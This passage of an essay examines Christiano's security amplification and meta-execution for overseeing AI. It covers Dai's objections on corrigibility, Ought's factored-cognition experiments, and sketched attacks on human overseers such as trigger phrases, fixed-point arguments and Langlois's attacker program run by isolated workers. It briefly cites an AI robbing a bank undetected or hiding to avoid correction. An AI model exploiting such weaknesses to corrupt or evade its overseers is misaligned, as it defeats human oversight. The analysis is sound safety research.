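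Suppose H receives a long argument for sabotaging the transit authority and asks a helper, "Is this argument sound?", with the full text attached. H would almost never ask this subquestion unless the original question contained the same argument. H has divided the work without removing any information, so the helper is in as much danger as H was. To split the work usefully, H would have to ask about parts of the argument, using questions that many other arguments could also have prompted.

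Christiano thought that the inequality understates how much simpler the pieces become. An incoming question usually comes from a range of possible questions, which in effect adds possible parents, and a very simple subquestion may be likely under µ for other reasons. But µ leaves out the strategies of swindlers, so a short subquestion could contain a well-known trick without being simple in this sense. The inequality therefore doesn't measure how easily an attacker could write that subquestion.

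### Each round has to multiply the attacker's work

If the simplest attack on a group is only slightly more complex than kᴬ, the group is technically more secure than its members, but the gain could be only a thousandth of a bit per round. Christiano wanted very high security after a realistic number of rounds, so he asked that each round multiply the difficulty of an attack.

Doubling the attacker's work adds one bit of security. Suppose the simplest attack on H has 20 bits, or about a million samples, and the designers want 100 bits. If each round doubles the work, they need 80 rounds. If each round multiplies the work by ten, it adds about 3.3 bits, and they need 25 rounds. But if each round only adds another million samples, 80 rounds would bring the total to 81 million, or about 26 bits, and a computer could test that many messages on a stolen model of H.

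The amount of work the defenders must do also matters. If every round used ten times as many people and only doubled the attacker's work, then after ten rounds the defenders would need ten billion times as many people, while the attacker would have to do only about a thousand times as much work. Distillation is supposed to prevent this by replacing each group with one fast model before the next round begins. The gain in security therefore has to last through training, and any new weaknesses the model picks up will reduce it.

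Some starting policies are too insecure for amplification to help. Christiano imagined an agent that fails whenever it sees or thinks the phrase "one more" and conceded that "we probably can't really help it". The agent would run into the phrase during ordinary work. Suppose the phrase occurs in one message in a thousand, which makes it an attack of about 10 bits. A task that takes a thousand messages would then trigger the failure about 63% of the time, even with nobody attacking. Splitting up the task would probably make failure more likely, because the workers have to write to each other and any of them might use the phrase.

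People are less fragile than this example supposes, since they manage to work together in offices. But the example shows that a weakness would rule H out only if it were common enough to come up in the small questions H can't avoid. A badly designed answer form might be such a weakness, as might a habit of agreeing with whatever comes first. A bizarre message that drives H mad would matter much less at the start if it were hard enough to find.

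### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers and cryptographers have both proved theorems about building something strong out of weak parts, and it's tempting to borrow a threshold from them. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the engineering case in lectures he gave in 1952, *Probabilistic Logics*. His basic part takes three inputs and outputs whatever the majority of them say, but it malfunctions with probability ε. If the inputs should all agree and each is wrong independently with probability η (eta), the output is wrong with a probability of at most

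ε + 3η².

The term 3η² is the failure rate of a three-way vote, and ε accounts for failures in the part that counts the votes.

Von Neumann found that repeated voting can hold errors down only if the error rate ε is below 1/6. Above that, the output drifts towards a coin flip, however good the inputs were. This limit applies to parts that only correct errors. His construction for a complete circuit, where other parts do the computing, needs ε below 0.73%. The requirement is much stricter because computing spreads errors here too. At a rate of 0.41%, the finished circuit would be wrong about 2% of the time.

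The error rate of a circuit with a single output line can't fall below ε, because the last part, which produces the output, can itself fail. An amplified system could have the same problem if one person writes the final answer. Von Neumann avoided this by carrying each message on a large bundle of wires and reading the message from a sufficiently large majority of them. This worked only if the errors were scattered at random across the bundle. When one wire splits into three, all three carry the same signal, including any error, so he added a stage that shuffled the wires before each new vote.

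I think the analogy with people fails most clearly at the shuffling stage. Von Neumann could restore independence by shuffling because the correlation came from the wiring. Ten copies of H share a weakness because they are copies, so an argument that works on one will work on the rest, however the designers shuffle them. Von Neumann also assumed that parts fail independently of each other and of the state of the network, though he admitted that dependent failures would be more realistic. Neither assumption covers an opponent who studies the parts and chooses an input to break them.

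### Making hard problems harder

Cryptography does have an opponent. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, like multiplying two large primes. Garg (2026), in *One-Way Functions*, calls such a function weak if every efficient attacker fails to reverse it with some noticeable probability, and strong if every efficient attacker almost always fails. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 how to build a strong one-way function from a weak one. Brzuska, Couteau and colleagues describe the method in *On Derandomizing Yao's Weak-to-Strong OWF Construction*. If an efficient attacker can reverse the weak function with probability at most 1 − 1/p(n), where n measures the size of the problem, then combining n·p(n) copies with separate inputs is enough. An attacker who succeeded 90% of the time on each copy, independently, would succeed on all of 100 copies less than three times in 100,000.

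That looks a lot like what Christiano wants, since it multiplies a modest amount of security. But the result needs a proof, because a real attacker need not treat the copies independently. Applebaum and Haitner (2018), in *Foundation of Cryptography*, warn against assuming that doing something hard many times must be proportionally harder. Multiplying an n-by-n matrix by one vector takes about n² steps, but multiplying it by n vectors takes far fewer than n³, because the work can overlap. Attacking ten copies of H could take no more work than attacking one, since an argument that works on one copy needs no changes for the other nine.

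Yao's attacker also has to solve every copy, whereas corrupting a single member may be enough when a group of people works on one answer. If so, a larger group gives the attacker more chances. The copies in Yao's construction receive random inputs, but someone attacking an amplified system can choose its input.

H also answers questions in conversation. Dodis, Jain and colleagues (2012) note in *Counterexamples to Hardness Amplification Beyond Negligible* that, for interactive games in general, playing many copies in parallel may not make winning any harder. We therefore can't assume that more copies mean more security, but this doesn't rule out security amplification, which breaks questions up instead of repeating them.

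Even the positive results may not offer the kind of improvement Christiano needs. In *Lower bounds on the query complexity of non-uniform and adaptive reductions*, Artemenko and Shaltiel (2011) study amplification for functions that are hard to compute. They observe that every known result of this type lowers the attacker's success rate but guarantees this only against attackers with fewer resources than before. Christiano needs the finished system to resist attackers far stronger than those H could resist at the start.

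Nobody has proved a threshold for human security. The 3.5% figure applies only to chance failures in one toy design, and von Neumann's 0.73% applies only to one way of wiring circuits. The condition kᴬ > k⁰ is more relevant, but it compares two unknown quantities on a scale that Christiano didn't trust. Both quantities can change with the design, since a better-prepared H should raise kᴬ and splitting questions more finely should lower k⁰.

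## Can people be protected by showing them only small pieces of a problem?

Splitting a question into harmless pieces helps only if people can still use the pieces to answer it. Christiano proposed meta-execution as a way to do this without letting any one worker read the whole question. Each worker gets a short message that may contain pointers to other messages or workers, and can pass a pointer on without looking at what it refers to.

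### One sentence and many workers

Suppose a consultant's report on the transit plan contains the sentence "The authority hid the costs." Five workers each see one word of it. A sixth worker receives the message "the sentence with words [1], [2], [3], [4] and [5]", where the numbers are pointers to the words. This worker therefore knows the length of the sentence but none of its words.

The sixth worker asks the others what part of speech each word is, learns that [3] is a verb with [2] as its subject and [5] as its object, and describes the sentence as "the claim that [2] did [3] to [5]". A worker on the cost comparison might receive only this description. They could ask whether [5] relates to money, and whether doing [3] to something makes it harder to find out about. Both answers are yes, so they recommend checking any figures that came from [2]. This is a sensible conclusion, reached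 without anyone reading more than one word of the sentence.

Workers can open a pointer, start a new worker, send a worker a message and read the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses one unit of a budget, which might start at a billion units, and a worker who asks for help must pass on part of what remains. Workers who run out must reply at once, even if they can only say that they needed more. The system gets the final answer by asking equally small questions, such as whether a number is even or odd.

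Christiano assumes that the workers are digital and easy to copy. When a worker answers a question, the system keeps the worker as they were and creates a second copy who remembers the exchange. He chose this rule so that workers would never need to know who else relied on data they might change. The rule may also help with security, because a copy who hasn't read a harmful message is always available. But the system would have to notice the harm before going back to that copy.

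Dai asked to see the method applied to a subtly ambiguous sentence, in which "some of the undisciplined children" in a class "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano's worker tries every way of cutting the list of words in two. For each cut, the worker asks other workers what each half could mean, then how plausible each pair of meanings would be together. If the cut comes after "class", one half refers to a group of children and the other describes what they couldn't do.

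This recovers the obvious reading. Dai had also seen a looser reading, in which the undisciplined children in general tended to be unable to sit still. Christiano wasn't sure the workers would find the looser reading without searching a very large database for similar uses.

He added that working through the whole tree of questions would be exponentially slow. A 20-word sentence can be broken down into single words in about 1.8 billion ways, but it contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words, so most of the work is repetition. Distillation should avoid much of this repetition by training a model to answer for a whole phrase in one step.

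### How small is a safe piece?

William Saunders, who took part in the discussion with Dai, thought people were confusing two versions of the scheme. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between 15 minutes and a day to deal with a request in ordinary language, and can read as much as time allows. In low-bandwidth oversight, a person may see only inputs from a fixed, finite set. This limit applies to helpers' replies as well as to the original question, because a corrupted helper could otherwise pass on an attack.

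Saunders found high-bandwidth oversight easier to picture and thought some version of it could be built immediately, but he doubted that it would stay secure as the system grew. A worker who came across a harmful argument could pass it to others, and adding workers makes it more likely that someone will come across one. He believed Christiano was relying mainly on low-bandwidth oversight. Christiano also had some hope that other techniques could make the final model safe even if its overseer was insecure.

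Estimates of how small the set has to be rest on intuition so far. Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ queries (about 27 bits) would not contain an attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He didn't know where between the two attacks would start to appear, but he thought a red team could test the 10⁸ figure directly.

Saunders worked out roughly how much a person could see if these numbers were the size of the set:

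| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 | 20 |

The figures for typical English look generous because they assume only about 2.6 bits per word. That is equivalent to a reader always narrowing the next word down to about six equally likely choices, which is hard to do without context.

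The table also makes the workers look more restricted than they need to be. The designers could fill their 10⁸ places with questions that come up often, such as "Which of [1] and [2] would cost more to build?", instead of every string of five letters, nearly all of which are gibberish. A long question takes up only one place, just as a short one does, and the material behind the pointers takes up none.

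Christiano and Saunders were also counting different things. Christiano was thinking of 10⁸ random samples from µ, his distribution of ordinary queries, and Saunders of 10⁸ different inputs. Suppose the designers allow exactly the queries with a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ under µ. There can be at most 10⁸ of these, because their probabilities can't add up to more than one. But 10⁸ random samples would not check them all, since a query with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁸ has a 37% chance of never turning up. The samples would also include millions of queries from outside the set, such as random strings of characters. So finding no problems in the samples is good evidence about the questions workers usually get, but to clear the whole set somebody would have to check every query in it.

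### A person or a table of answers?

If the set of allowed inputs is finite, the designers could give H every input and record the answers in a table. A computer could then replace H by looking up each answer. If H doesn't always give the same answer to the same input, the designers could ask several times and record how often each answer comes up.

At 30 seconds per answer, 10⁸ inputs would take about 400 person-years, which a large company could afford. 10³⁰ inputs would take more than 10²⁴ person-years, so a table of that size is only a thought experiment, which Saunders used to test people's intuitions. Anyone who doubts that a computer could design a transit system with any number of lookups in such a table should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could.

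The table would make the human much easier to secure. Nobody can flatter it, threaten it or wear it down over a long conversation, because its answer to one message doesn't depend on the messages before it. The designers would only have to show that H gave good answers to a particular list of questions, in an ordinary office with time to check them, rather than that H can stand up to clever people in general. That claim is much weaker than the one Christiano made in 2016, and more believable. It still leaves open how the answers combine.

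Showing people only small pieces of a problem also raises the question of why the scheme needs a human. In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai asked whether people who can't use their own understanding of a request are just "human transistors" carrying out somebody else's algorithm. If so, the designers might as well program the algorithm into a computer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly didn't see how many not very bright agents could add up to a powerful understanding unless they were in effect running AI code that they didn't understand.

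Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that a system becomes misaligned because some process inside it is optimising for the wrong thing. He wanted to build weak agents that contain no such process, then combine them without introducing one.

Christiano gave Dai two reasons why the scheme could still be useful. The first was that people can do far more than a hand-written program, even on small inputs. The second was that somebody might find an algorithm that works but is too slow to be practical, and amplification and distillation could turn it into something fast enough to compete with other AI. He considered the second reason more important. Dai pointed out that the algorithm could then replace the human, and Christiano agreed.

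He thought that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance it will use an explicit set of reasoning steps that people understand, and a 50% chance it will use a messier set learned from humans. So even on his view, the finished method might not depend on anyone's intuitive judgment.

Saunders thought people would still be useful because they are easy to instruct. A person can list several meanings of the word "bank" without preparation, while a program would need a dictionary. Dai replied that dictionaries already exist and are not very expensive to make.

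Saunders also pointed out that the limit applies only to what people see while answering. Beforehand, the designers can train them for as long as they like, give them a manual on how people misread small questions, and have a red team look for questions that cause them to make mistakes. Dai had trouble imagining training that would let people detect misunderstandings from such small inputs, unless it amounted to teaching them an algorithm.

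### What people know only when they see the whole

Dai's main objection starts with the example of translation. People fluent in French and English can translate a sentence, but they can't write down everything they know about how to do it. Much of this knowledge becomes available only when they read the whole sentence. If they see one word at a time, they can't use that knowledge or explain it to a colleague who might use it for them. Christiano credited Dai with the example and accepted that translations would get worse.

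In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* Dai argued that the knowledge that makes H safe could be lost in the same way. H has to understand a request before dividing it up, and natural language is full of ambiguity. Somebody with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence has a second meaning, so they take it too literally.

Suppose the mayor asks H to get the residents of the old town on board with a new tram line. Anyone who reads the whole request knows that the mayor wants the residents' support. A worker who sees only "get the residents on board" might think the task is to get them onto a vehicle.

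H also has to be corrigible. Dai noticed that when he tries to be corrigible, he builds a picture of the user, uses it to interpret the request, and looks for a course of action that respects the user's values and keeps the user in control. Much of this depends on background knowledge and judgment that he couldn't put into words. H might know at once that a misleading leaflet would horrify the mayor, but a worker who has been asked only for the cheapest way to win support has no particular reason to think of that.

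Showing H only small pieces of a problem improves safety but loses some of the judgment H was there to supply, since much of H's judgment about transit plans may be unspoken.

Dai thought the same difficulty would arise if the system tried to relearn the missing knowledge from books, recordings or people outside it. The system may corrupt an outsider by showing them large pieces of a problem and then learn from the corrupted outsider, but an outsider who sees only small pieces can't supply what the system needs. He also saw little point in using the workers if they only add literal-minded steps, since ordinary machine learning could learn from the same sources directly. He concluded that corrigibility can't be learned safely, at least not in any way that was clear to him.

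### The impoverished overseer

Christiano proposed dividing up tasks even though he accepted that the system would lose some abilities. Dividing tasks in effect replaces the original human with what he called an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. After enough rounds, the system might have no knowledge of French and could only recommend looking things up in a French dictionary. It would then have to learn from outside sources, including human experts, and weigh the benefits of each source against the risks. He conceded that this doesn't eliminate the danger, but he hoped it would keep the danger separate from the system's own training.

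Christiano disagreed with Dai about how much understanding has to be preserved when a problem is split into small pieces. Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and breaks into a bank undetected, because it doesn't know the user would think this was wrong. Christiano called that a failure of competence, and said the AI would be incorrigible if it had avoided detection to stop the user from correcting it. He thought a system could reliably avoid such deliberate interference long before it understood everything the user cares about, and that a system that stays open to correction might recover from its other mistakes.

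So the workers would have to start with only a small core of reasoning. As the system is amplified, this core must not lead it to work against the user, and the system must get better at understanding people, including noticing when a request is ambiguous. Christiano was not optimistic about finding a core that was already good at these things, and he agreed that a small core could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors.

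Dai accepted that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility, and added a notice to his essay. But he still expected that a system worse than a human assistant at understanding its user would have to refuse most requests or make many more mistakes. Christiano didn't think such a system would necessarily be more dangerous than a human assistant, because understanding the user is only one of many things that affect safety. He also thought that a system of human-level ability might be no worse at understanding people, since this would depend mostly on the model's size and what it was trained to predict.

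Even the narrower goal may be hard to pursue in small pieces. Christiano suggested that workers who have a description of the user's values should ask what to do given that the description is their best guess, rather than which action is best according to the description. The first question gives them a reason to check with the user. They should also reject any step that would take away the user's ability to stop them.

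The distinction is easy to miss. Both Dai and Saunders misunderstood Christiano's original example of the faulty question, and Dai guessed that more than 80% of its readers had too. Those readers had the whole essay, while a worker who sees only a few words would have to get the distinction right from training alone.

Breaking a task into small pieces may also make it harder for a model to learn. Machine translators learn from pairs of sentences without an explicit theory of grammar, but Christiano's workers would have to translate by analysing the parts of a sentence, which requires much more knowledge of linguistics. Dai pointed out that linguistics might be harder for a model to learn than translation. Likewise, a model might learn to predict some property of a molecule from examples, while the workers would have to simulate its quantum mechanics. Christiano agreed that this is a general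 restriction on iterated amplification. If the small questions are harder to learn than the original task, distillation may fail even though the workers could answer correctly with unlimited time.

Christiano called Dai's essay "a reasonable but not decisive objection", and thought that trying to build a suitable core would settle more than comparing intuitions about whether one exists. Saunders became more nervous about the approach. He thought it no longer made sense to describe low-bandwidth oversight as an AI learning from humans how to reason, because people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly and then teach the AI the result.

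### Can restricted people still reason about anything?

The scheme requires its workers to be universal, meaning that enough copies of them, combined in the right way, can carry out reasoning of any sophistication. They may still fail at some problems because they lack the facts. Nobody knows whether ordinary people are universal. If they are, some finite set of questions must be enough, since a person can ask only finitely many questions in a lifetime, but that set might be far too large to be safe.

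In 2019, Christiano tried to make the idea more precise. He compared a question-answering system, A, with any simpler computation, C, from the point of view of an observer. Let E be the observer's expectations, and Eᴬ and Eᶜ the expectations of A and C. A dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X,

E[X | Φ] = E[Eᴬ[X] | Φ],

where Φ (phi) is any reasonably simple piece of information about what A and C believe. Suppose the observer learns that A expects a tunnel to cost 300 million and C expects it to cost 500 million. If A dominates C, the observer will expect about 300 million, because A should already have taken into account anything useful that C knows. A is universal if it dominates every such C when it has only slightly more computing power.

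The definition matters for security because C could be an attacker. If C has a plan to trick A, and A dominates C, the observer has no reason to expect the plan to succeed. It could still succeed if C makes a foolish guess that happens to be right.

Restricting the workers makes the condition harder to meet. If the observer, H, speaks French, H will trust their own translation over one from a group that has seen only separate words, so the group can't be universal from H's point of view. Christiano suggested judging the group from a point of view that is restricted in the same way, though he admitted that this risks begging the question.

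He compared a restricted viewpoint to ignorance of chemistry when a reader objected that people have no reason to trust such a viewpoint over their own. He argued that you should be fairly happy with an AI that you would expect to be safe if you knew very little chemistry, even though it might cause an accident that a chemist would have foreseen. That seems right for chemistry, because people don't usually need it to tell whether somebody is deceiving them. The comparison is much less reassuring if the workers can no longer sense when somebody is deceiving them, which is close to what Dai was worried about.

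Christiano was no more confident about people without restrictions. He didn't think his idealised systems would be universal if they contained an unrestricted human, because arbitrarily complex inputs would probably make that human behave badly. He wanted a set of inputs small enough that people would behave reasonably on all of it, and rich enough that they would remain universal. Even then, he thought a team might need further protection, because it could behave badly in unusual situations that none of its members would see as a whole.

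He also added a note to his 2016 essay on security amplification, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but it was now clear that "meta-execution on its own can't work". He didn't give a reason in the note, but his discussion with Dai suggests it was that explicit reasoning can't replace everything a model learns by trial and error.

Christiano imagined a black box containing a random circuit with 20 logic gates. Someone who sees only its inputs and outputs will eventually have to guess at the circuit and test the guesses. Similarly, a neural network may find a rule that predicts well although nobody can explain why. Workers who can't use such rules will fall behind systems that can. But if they search for rules that happen to work, they take on what Christiano called "all the normal problems with ML", including the chance of selecting something harmful. They would need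 a way to check rules they can't break down into reasons, which meta-execution doesn't provide.

### Experiments with isolated workers

Factored cognition means dividing a problem among people who each have little context. Christiano tried meta-execution while working on a programming project called dwimmer. He became significantly more optimistic about the idea, though he wasn't sure it would be a practical way to automate programming.

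He also played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about the contents of an image that the judge can't see. One might claim that the image shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then support this by claiming that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. If their disagreement comes down to a single pixel, the judge may look at it. Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, and he took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify images. But three informal rounds are weak evidence, and both debaters could see the whole image. Workers who each see only a few pixels would first have to work out what the image shows.

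In 2018 Ought, a research non-profit, was planning experiments to study factored cognition more systematically. One question was whether people who didn't know the material could solve a mathematics textbook problem by delegating parts of it to others who didn't know it either, with each person working for 15 minutes. Fifteen minutes with a textbook is high-bandwidth oversight, so Saunders reasoned that if people fail under these conditions, they will also fail with much smaller pieces. Even if they succeed, somebody still has to show that each 15-minute task can be divided further.

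In January 2020, Ought reported an experiment with smaller pieces. Participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step, without the review or the rest of the argument. They could identify some bad arguments because a step looked implausible. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. This is discouraging for a scheme that might need millions of steps, although better instructions and more practice could reduce the disagreement.

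More recent evidence, such as the study by Shi, Christ and colleagues in which an AI system split up the questions, is about dividing tasks rather than isolating people. Even if each person judges a small piece well, whoever divides the problem decides which pieces they see.

None of these experiments tested whether showing people only small pieces of a problem protects them from an attacker. In the discussion of Dai's essay, one commenter proposed a test in which a malicious expert would recommend deceptive actions in a simulated environment, and isolated workers would have to catch every one without knowing the context. Ought had no plans to run the experiment at the time.

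## Which human weaknesses could survive amplification?

Christiano proposed a test for weaknesses that might defeat his method. A weakness is an obstruction if it does not become significantly harder to exploit after a round of amplification. An alarming weakness is therefore tolerable if attacking it takes twice as much work after every round, but even a mild one could defeat the method if it never gets harder to exploit. In 2016 he considered three candidates in a discussion he described as informal and rambling.

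He also ruled out passing the test by having the team discover and correct its own weakness. A capable enough team might manage this, but the early teams won't be that capable, and the system eventually has to face attackers smarter than itself. Amplification therefore has to protect people from weaknesses that nobody has identified. It might do so because what each worker sees depends on both the attacker's input and what the other workers did to that input before passing it on.

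### A phrase that disables the reader

The first candidate is an agent that fails whenever it encounters the phrase "not playing solitaire". Christiano made the problem harder by supposing that the agent fails even if it only thinks of the phrase. An agent that reads one letter at a time might get as far as "not playing so", imagine how the sentence could end, and fail before finishing the phrase.

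In meta-execution, no worker has to read the fatal phrase, because each receives a description containing pointers, such as "the claim that [1] is not doing [2]". But the workers also write messages to each other, and one of them might write the phrase. Christiano proposes that workers choose their wording partly at random. An attacker would then have to create a situation in which workers are likely to write the phrase despite this randomness.

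Suppose a thought takes three words to express and each word has ten acceptable alternatives. A worker choosing at random among the 1,000 possible wordings has a 0.1% chance of picking the fatal one. Over 10,000 messages, the fatal wording would almost certainly appear at least once. Everybody who read the original message would have failed together, but random wording scatters the failures by chance. This turns the attack into a reliability problem, which voting can help with.

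Christiano's defence is weak where there are few ways to say something. A street name or a legal term has no good synonyms, and an attacker can pick the topic. The defence also does nothing if the idea itself causes the harm, since every wording conveys the same idea. It is fairly convincing against an attack that relies on an arbitrary and unusual phrase. People probably have few vulnerabilities to such phrases, though trained models may have more.

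### An argument that is too convincing

The second candidate is vulnerability to arguments that cause harm through their meaning. Even if H judges other people's arguments well enough that hearing one usually makes H's beliefs more accurate, a much more capable intelligence might still be able to convince H of almost anything.

Christiano hoped the workers could judge such an argument without any one of them having to take in all of it. One worker might be asked, "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?", and would answer by asking others smaller questions. H could then look at the record of how the group reached its conclusion. Christiano considers an evaluation bad if a person who fully understood how the argument persuaded them would not think it should have. For example, if H learns that they approved a tunnel mainly because the report repeated its conclusion forty times, H will probably withdraw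 the approval.

An evaluation could still go wrong in two ways. A single step might contain a trick, in which case another round of amplification can break that step down further. Or every step might look fine while H is mistaken about what the steps together establish.

The second problem appeared in Ought's (2020) film-review experiment, where each participant judged one step of an argument. An expert read a whole review, wrote a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported it with subclaims and quotations. Another expert chose quotations to rebut each step. At least four people judged every step, and a claim passed only if all its steps seemed likely to be valid. With the most favourable settings, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and under different settings nine false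 claims passed.

In eight of those nine cases, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film had political content and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was actually pleased about the spread of the film's artistic view of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals and no quotation could show that the evidence was missing.

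In the experiment, judgments were slightly better when arguments had a layer of subclaims between the quotations and the claim, but Ought couldn't tell whether the difference was real. It expected simpler steps and written rebuttals to help but had not yet tried them.

### An argument that passes every review

If H can misjudge a sequence of steps, one remedy is to have H review the evaluation as well. Let a₀ be the attacker's argument, a₁ the record of how H evaluated a₀, a₂ the record of how H evaluated a₁, and so on. An ordinary trick might convince H at a₀ but look suspicious at a₁ or a₂. Christiano worried about an argument that remains convincing at every level, which he called a fixed point.

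An argument like this would cap the system's security. Suppose the easiest ordinary trick initially takes 2²⁰ attempts to find, or about a million, and each round of amplification doubles that number. Suppose also that a fixed-point argument takes 2⁴⁰ attempts to find. After t rounds, the attacker needs

min(2²⁰⁺ᵗ, 2⁴⁰)

attempts. The first 20 rounds make the system a million times harder to attack, and later rounds add nothing, because the attacker can use the argument that works at every level. In practice the attacker may not need a true fixed point. An argument that survives 30 levels of review is good enough against a system that stops at 25.

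Christiano found it very hard to think of a plainly wrong argument with this property. He also suspected that if an argument kept convincing people under careful review, it was "convincing for endorsed reasons", and he wasn't sure anyone should call it unreasonable. His view has some merit, because iterated amplification has no outside standard for judging arguments. If H would accept an argument even with a complete understanding of how it persuaded them, it's hard to say what makes H wrong.

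People can review a judgment many times without understanding it completely. Suppose a test for cracked tunnel segments is right 99% of the time. It flags a segment, and a consultant concludes that the segment is almost certainly cracked. But if only 10 of the city's 10,000 segments are cracked, the test will flag about 10 cracked segments and about 100 sound ones, so a flagged segment has only about a 9% chance of being cracked.

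Somebody who doesn't know this may accept the consultant's conclusion because the test is so accurate. If asked whether it was reasonable to trust such an accurate test, they will say yes, and they will approve of that answer for the same reason. More levels of review don't help, because the reviewer applies the same mistaken rule at each one. They will notice the error only if somebody asks a different question, such as how many segments are cracked in the first place.

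A well-trained H would ask that question, and a worker who had to break the inference down might too, so this is not a fixed point for everyone. Still, it shows how an argument can pass every review and be wrong by a standard that H would accept after learning a little more. Christiano's reply works if "endorsed" means endorsed after H has considered everything relevant, but the system can only check whether H endorses the argument after the reviews it carries out.

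An attacker can also make passing review weaker evidence that an argument is sound. Passing is good evidence if sound arguments pass far more often than unsound ones, but an attacker can test unsound arguments in advance and submit only those that pass.

Christiano thought a more ordinary failure was much more likely, in which meta-execution can't evaluate arguments and people have to go back to judging them directly. H would then face the original argument without the method's protection.

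### Reactions that nobody can explain

The third candidate is a faulty intuition. At some point H reaches a question, which might take 20 seconds to ask, that H can't break down any further. H has an answer but can't say where it came from. Most such answers may be sound, but an attacker could arrange for an important decision to depend on a bad one. Christiano's example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes a person panic and answer irrationally.

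He suggested several ways for the rest of the system to limit the damage. It could ask the question again with the details changed at random, so that a quirk of one wording would not decide the outcome. It could compare H's answers to a range of similar questions, or have workers examine the question abstractly for reasons to distrust an intuitive answer. It could also treat H's reaction as evidence. If a thought experiment makes H feel that some action is extraordinarily important, that is a reason to take the action seriously, but not a decisive one.

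These precautions work best against narrow faults, because a broad bias would produce the same answer in every variant. If H consistently underweights costs that fall due in thirty years, a hundred versions of the transit question will all agree, which will make the bias look like a considered judgment. Christiano replied, much as he had about arguments, that if a reaction survives all these checks, it isn't clear on what grounds we call it a vulnerability. This reply is harder to accept for an unexplained intuition, because H can't endorse reasons H can't access.

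Treating a reaction as mere evidence also has a drawback when the reaction is right. A commenter on Dai's December 2018 post about idealised humans argued that reflection is dangerous and gut reactions are the real safeguard. For example, a grand theory of society might imply that a whole class of people must die to bring about a golden age, and the person who refuses is the one who feels in their gut that killing so many people is wrong.

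Dai replied that gut reactions come from a narrow range of experience, so people can't rely on them outside it. He imagined a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved by accident. He asked whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, and whether it matters if the player saves the game first but never plans to resume it, or if an identical copy is running on the same machine. Always refusing to shut it down is also risky, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. Dai agreed that reflection goes wrong quite often, but he saw no alternative to getting better at it.

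Another commenter answered Dai's questions with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the worst crime is to destroy something unique and irreplaceable. Dai objected by describing two isolated computers, each containing one creature, where one creature can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. As Dai read it, the principle would permit this, because the first creature never had access to the other's knowledge and so loses nothing. He thought the principle left out the creatures' conscious experiences. The commenter replied that the principle was meant for realistic situations and didn't have to cover every imaginable one.

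Dai used an intuition about a very unfamiliar situation to reject a theory, just after warning against trusting such intuitions. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because he thinks intuition and explicit reasoning check each other.

Meta-execution makes such checks difficult because workers who know the conclusion only as [x] can't be horrified by it, even if it calls for mass murder. The same abstraction protects them from manipulative thought experiments. Someone could read the full conclusion before the system acts on it, but that person would be exposed to whatever the attacker had put there.

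### Sound workers and an attacker's program

All three of Christiano's candidates work by making some individual fail. Eric Langlois proposed an attack that doesn't need any individual to fail. It won $3,000 of the $10,000 offered in *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for the best evidence that Christiano's approach was doomed, which closed on 20 April 2018.

Langlois started from the Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program by reading and writing symbols on a long tape according to a table of rules. Workers in meta-execution could imitate one by keeping the tape's contents behind one pointer and the current position behind another. They could therefore carry out any computation that somebody described to them, within the limits of their budget. This ability is called Turing completeness.

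Suppose the consultant's report on the transit plan includes an appendix of several thousand rules for "reconciling the figures". One worker looks up which rule applies to entry [1], another makes the replacement, and a third moves on to the next entry. Each answers correctly and sees only a symbol or two. After a million steps, the reconciled figures turn out to be an instruction to award the contract to the consultant. The workers have run the consultant's program, though none of them was deceived about their own task.

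Langlois acknowledged that the framework's ability to run any program doesn't mean that every system built with it will do so for an attacker. But he pointed out that computer systems are often Turing complete by accident. On some processors, the instruction that copies data can carry out any computation by itself. In return-oriented programming, attackers who can't add code to a program take control by making it run fragments of its existing code in an order they choose. Langlois suspected that any system useful enough to answer general questions would be open to something similar.

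Saunders added that the designers might have to accept this and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find or seldom work. Showing each worker very little helps protect that worker, but it may make harmful inputs harder for the system as a whole to detect.

Being able to run any program isn't a weakness in itself. An accountant with a pencil can work through any program by hand, but usually won't act on the output of a stranger's program. A system could likewise run the consultant's rules to see what they produce, then treat the result as something the consultant wrote. The attack works only if the system loses track of where the result came from and adopts it as its own conclusion. This happens more easily when the result passes through a million small steps and no worker knows what the others are doing.

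If an attack like this works, it could well be an obstruction. Another round of amplification replaces each worker with a group that does the same small task more reliably. Since the attack depends on workers following the rules correctly, greater reliability would make the attacker's program run better. The system would need a way to track which conclusions an outsider had influenced, and breaking questions into smaller pieces doesn't provide one. Christiano described Langlois's argument as an intuition pump for why security amplification may be harder than people think. That seems fair, since Langlois didn't construct an attack on an actual system.

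### Corruption that spreads

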